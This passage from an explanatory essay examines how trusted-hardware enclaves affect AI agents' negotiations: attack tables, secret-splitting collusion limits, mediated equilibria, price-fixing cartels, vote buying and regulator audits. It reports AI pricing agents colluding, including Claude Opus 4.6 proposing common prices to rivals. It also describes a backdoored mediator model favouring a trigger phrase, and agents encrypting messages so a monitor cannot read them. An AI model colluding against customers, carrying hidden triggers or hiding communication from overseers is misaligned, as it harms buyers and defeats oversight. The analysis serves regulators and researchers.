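| **Nobody** | Nothing | Withhold | Withhold |
| **The host of the mediator, or of Bob's enclave** | Read, bias, withhold | Read, bias, withhold | Bias, withhold |
| **The host of Alice's enclave** | There isn't one | Read, bias, withhold | Read, bias, withhold |
| **The chip vendor** | Nothing, unless they can divert Alice to a fake mediator | Read, bias, withhold | Bias, withhold |
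| **The author of the agreed program** | Read, bias, withhold | Read, bias, withhold | There is no agreed program |

If the enclaves accept old states, the mediator's host can help Bob without breaking anything, and if the program is duplicated, Bob can read Alice's strategy on his own.

With separate programs, Alice chooses the only host that could read her strategy, but Bob chooses the host that could help him forge an attestation. With a shared mediator, they have to agree on a single host that could do both.

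A vendor could do more damage with two enclaves than with one. Intel, for example, could certify an attestation key for an ordinary computer in Bob's office. If both enclaves are supposed to run the same program, Alice's enclave would then send her strategy to that computer. If each side runs its own program, hers would cooperate with whatever Bob runs there. A simple lookup in a cloud's registry wouldn't catch this, because Intel could put the identifier of a real cloud machine in the certificate. With one shared enclave, a false certificate is useless to Bob as long as Alice reaches the real machine. A vendor would be risking its whole business for one customer's deal, so this is mainly a worry if a government can compel it.

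Bob could probably get help most easily from the mediator's author. If the mediator uses the halfway rule for prices, the author could add a line that sets the price at Alice's minimum whenever Bob's maximum ends in .0317, and disguise it as a rounding rule. If the program is short, Alice can protect herself by reading it before she accepts it. But if the mediator contains a language model, the author could train it to favour whoever uses a certain phrase. The measurement would still match the agreed model, and reading the code wouldn't reveal the bias. Separate programs have no common author, but both agents might use the same library to check attestations, and a flaw in it would affect both.

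### Splitting a secret among several hosts

Alice can protect her secret from a single corrupt host by splitting it among several providers. Stephenson and colleagues propose a version in which any k providers can reconstruct an invention from their encrypted shares, while any smaller group learns nothing. They then work out when k providers would profit from colluding.

Suppose the secret is worth ω and the colluders divide it equally. If they get caught, each pays a penalty C and keeps nothing. Write d for the chance that they get caught. Collusion doesn't pay if each provider's expected gain is no larger than its expected penalty:

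(1 − d) × ω/k ≤ d × C

Suppose also that each provider's breach has an independent chance p of coming to light, and that one discovery exposes the whole group. All k breaches stay hidden with probability (1 − p)^k, so d = 1 − (1 − p)^k. Putting this into the inequality and solving for ω gives the most valuable secret that is safe:

ω ≤ k × (1 − (1 − p)^k) × C / (1 − p)^k

The paper's main text derives the same formula, but from an inequality that puts the chance of getting caught at p^k. That can't be right, because it would make large conspiracies harder to detect than small ones. The appendix has the correct inequality.

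With p at 50% and a penalty of $1 million, the limits are:

| Providers needed to read the secret | Chance of getting caught | Limit if breaches are independent | Limit if breaches come to light together or not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 50% | $1 million | $1 million |
| **2** | 75% | $6 million | $2 million |
| **3** | 87.5% | $21 million | $3 million |

The chances in the second column are for independent breaches. The limit in the third column grows quickly because each extra provider shrinks the others' shares and makes discovery more likely.

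The last column shows what can happen if all the providers use the same vendor's chips. The same flaw then makes every machine vulnerable, and whatever reveals one breach may reveal them all. The chance of getting caught stays at 50% however many providers collude, so the limit for three drops from $21 million to $3 million. It falls further, to $1 million, if one attacker can use the flaw against all three providers, because that attacker doesn't have to share the gains. An outsider with no business to lose might not face even the $1 million penalty. Alice can reduce this risk by using providers with different vendors' chips, but DDRop worked on both Intel's and AMD's.

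A 50% chance of discovery is also generous. Stephenson and colleagues estimate that each breach has a 0.5% chance of coming to light. In their setup, any three of five cloud providers can read the secret, and they assume that conspiracies attract extra attention, which raises the chance of getting caught to 4.4%. The penalty is $7.5 billion, one provider's share of all expected future profits from TEE services. With these numbers, the limit is about $1 billion. Without the extra attention, the formula above gives about $340 million. Both figures assume that a provider caught once would lose its TEE business for good.

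The limits hold only while the secret stays split, but the buyer's agent has to read an invention to judge it. The providers could run the agent on the shares with multi-party computation, but this would be very slow for a large language model. If one enclave reassembles the invention instead, its host can steal it without the other providers' help, so the limit is the same as with a single provider.

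### When a group could leave together

If there are more than two principals, some can collude against the rest. In an ordinary mediated equilibrium, nobody gains by withdrawing alone, but two participants might gain by withdrawing together. Monderer and Tennenholtz define a *strong mediated equilibrium* as one in which no group of any size can withdraw and coordinate its actions so that all its members do better.

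For example, suppose Alice's, Bob's and Carol's agents each name either one partner or "everyone". If all three name everyone, each gets 2. If two name each other, those two get 2.5 each and the third gets nothing. With any other combination, nobody gets anything. A mediator can name everyone on behalf of all three, and it can deter a single agent from leaving by having the other two name each other. But if Alice's and Bob's agents leave together, they can name each other and get 2.5 each. The mediator then acts only for Carol's agent and can't stop them.

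Monderer and Tennenholtz showed that this problem disappears in many *symmetric games*, where all players have the same options and swapping two players' actions swaps their payoffs. One of the two results Tennenholtz summarises applies to "balanced" games. Roughly, a symmetric game is balanced if no group can secure more per member than an equal share of the highest possible total. Every such game has a strong mediated equilibrium that reaches the highest total. Alice, Bob and Carol's game isn't balanced, because a pair can secure 2.5 each, which is more than the equal share of 2.

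The other result applies when only small groups can coordinate. If no group is larger than k, a mediator can reach the highest total payoff whenever k! (k factorial) divides the number of players. Israel's parliament has 120 members, which is 5!, so in a symmetric game among them a mediator could deter every group of up to five.

The reason is easiest to see with four players and groups of at most two. The four could always divide into two pairs, each getting at least what a pair can secure when the other two play against it, so the highest total for all four is at least twice that amount. The mediator can share this total equally, on average, by drawing lots for who plays which part. Any two players who stay therefore get at least as much between them as a pair can secure. If two players leave, the mediator makes the other two play against them. This holds the pair that left to that amount,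 so they can't both gain. The argument fails with three players because one is left over after the first pair forms.

A mediator can protect agreements in more games if it sees what the agents who leave do before it acts. *Group Dominant Strategies*, by Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz, covers games in which the players differ, such as computing jobs of different sizes, but have the same options and get the same payoff if they choose the same one. In these games, a fully informed mediator can protect the outcome that is best for the worst-off player against deviation by any group. An enclave would have this information only if all the players' actions passed through it, as messages pass through a router. The threats would be harder to carry out with separate programs, because the remaining agents would have to work out who had left and coordinate their response.

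### Cartels and bought votes

A strong mediated equilibrium protects the members of a group from one another, but it doesn't protect people outside the group. If Alice and Bob sell the same product, "cooperate" in their payoff table could mean charging a high price, and "defect" could mean undercutting. Either design can then keep both prices high, at their customers' expense.

AI agents sometimes set high prices without an enclave. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents built on the language model DeepSeek-R1 set prices repeatedly. Two agents told to value long-term profit charged about 22% more than the competitive price. This premium fell to 10% if one of them pursued only immediate profit, and to 7% if one had less data about its rival's past prices. Three agents told to value long-term profit charged 36% more, but five charged only 3%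 more.

In the theory behind these experiments, a cartel holds together because its members can detect undercutting and are patient enough to punish it. Attested agents could collude without that monitoring or patience, because each would know in advance that the other's program won't undercut. Enclaves might therefore stabilise cartels that would otherwise collapse, though the experiments didn't test this.

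Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, report that language models rarely punish a rival for cutting its price. They copied a running market, forced one agent in the copy to cut its price, and compared its rival's response with the rival's behavior in the original. Of nine pricing agents that ran on prompts without further training, only one punished the cut. An enclave could provide the enforcement that the other eight lacked.

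Trusted hardware could also hide the agreement. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes a simulated vending business in which Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common price levels to rival agents and later noted that the coordination had worked. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls such open discussion the easiest form of collusion to detect, because a monitor can read the agents' messages. If the agents run in enclaves and encrypt their messages to each other, the monitor can tell that they are communicating but can't read what they say.

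People can buy votes in the same way. Hacking Distributed's *On-Chain Vote Buying and the Rise of Dark DAOs* (2018) describes a *Dark DAO*, a hidden cartel that buys votes in decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), whose members vote on a blockchain. Buying votes is normally risky for both sides, because the buyer can't check a secret ballot and the seller can't be sure of getting paid. With paired enclaves, the seller's wallet program attests that it will vote as the buyer wants, and the buyer's program attests that it will pay. The buyer can use the seller's key to vote but not to spend the seller's money. The enclaves can also hide how many people have joined and wait to act until they control enough votes, so that nobody notices a failed attempt.

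A shared enclave can do this too. In *Liquefaction*, Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues (2024) built a wallet on a TEE-based blockchain that creates keys and never shows them to their owners. Rules attached to each key determine who can use it and for what, so an owner can rent out a vote, or a discount meant for one customer, without leaving a direct trace on the blockchain. They used the wallet to build a working vote-buying scheme.

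Members of such a cartel face the same risks as Alice. A seller who can forge an attestation can take the money and still vote however they like. Hacking Distributed notes that a wallet might steal from its user if Intel colluded with the buyer.

As a defence, Austgen and colleagues suggest asking voters for a proof of *complete knowledge*, which shows that one person knows the key and can use it without restriction. A voter whose key is locked in an enclave can't give this proof. Earlier versions of the proof needed TEEs or other special chips. *Human-Extractable ZK Proofs of Knowledge* (Yin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version that instead makes the voter solve CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. Any person who sees the puzzles and the program's queries can recover the key, so selling a vote would mean exposing the whole key. But if an AI model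 inside the enclave can solve the puzzles, no person has to see them.

A rule that requires complete knowledge would also block honest commitments, because Bob's enclave can't bind him if he has to keep a copy of the key to his disk.

### What can an outsider check?

Suppose a competition regulator wants to know whether ten sellers' agents are fixing prices. If all ten use a mediator whose program is public, the regulator can read one program and check its measurement. If each seller has its own agent, the regulator has to read ten programs and consider 45 pairs, and a seller can change its program at any time. With duplicated programs, all ten sellers might run the same public program, or each pair might run its own private one, for a total of 45.

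The regulator may still find a public mediator hard to judge. It would quickly spot a rule that sets the same high price for every seller who delegates. But a mediator that runs whatever agents the sellers submit looks harmless, even though the agents' private strategies could be fixing prices.

A cartel also has no reason to publish its mediator, so unless the law requires audits, they are most useful for agents that want to show they are honest. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) argues for certifying AI agents before they make market decisions. Attestation would suit such a scheme, because the regulator could publish the measurements of approved agents and anyone could check that a seller was using one.

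The paper considers the objection that human sellers may lawfully match each other's prices if they never agree to do so. This defence is weaker for two enclaves that check each other's measurements, because a list of approved programs looks much more like an agreement.

Regulators could also look at prices instead of code. Keppo and colleagues favour this, because high prices harm customers whatever the cause and nobody can fully explain how a language model chose them. Tran and Yu object that regulators can't tell from prices whether anyone is enforcing a cartel, and that the remedy depends on this. They trained one version of a small model against a rival that copied its last price, and another against a rival that undercut it. Both versions could earn the same high profits when paired with copies of themselves. Only the version trained against the undercutter punished price cuts, and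 it did so in four of nine training runs.

Their test requires copying the agents mid-session and running the copy differently. A malicious host does much the same in a rollback attack, so an enclave that resists rollback would also resist the test. The program could include an audit mode that gives the regulator a copy of the agents with invented inputs and no power to act. This mode would be part of the measured code, so Alice and Bob would know about it before they submitted anything.

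### Does an audit give the secrets away?

Alice might object to an auditor who can read both strategies, because the auditor could collude with Bob and tell him her minimum price. Adding such an auditor makes her secrets less safe even if the hardware is perfect.

An auditor who reads only the public program doesn't create this risk. Reading that program is enough to check a mediator that follows a fixed rule, but not one that runs private agents. To check private agents, the auditor could itself be a program in an enclave, as in Rowstron's system, though enough of its answers would still reveal a price. For price-fixing, the regulator might need only one answer, such as whether an agent's price depends on what its rival is attested to run.

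The enclave could also keep an encrypted record that the regulator opens only after a complaint. Alice's minimum may no longer be sensitive by then, especially if she has already sold the data. Several auditors could each hold a share of the key, so Bob would have to corrupt more than one. The calculation for colluding providers also applies to auditors, and those from the same office, like machines with the same chip, are not fully independent.

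Elections offer some evidence that checking and secrecy can go together. According to Hacking Distributed, real elections have used systems that let voters verify that their votes were counted correctly without giving up their privacy. But some electronic voting schemes gave voters a receipt that proved how they had voted, which made votes easy to sell. Agents have the same problem, because an attestation that proves to a regulator how an agent set its price could also prove it to a cartel. The enclave could give the regulator a kind of proof that Pass and colleagues designed to convince only its recipient.
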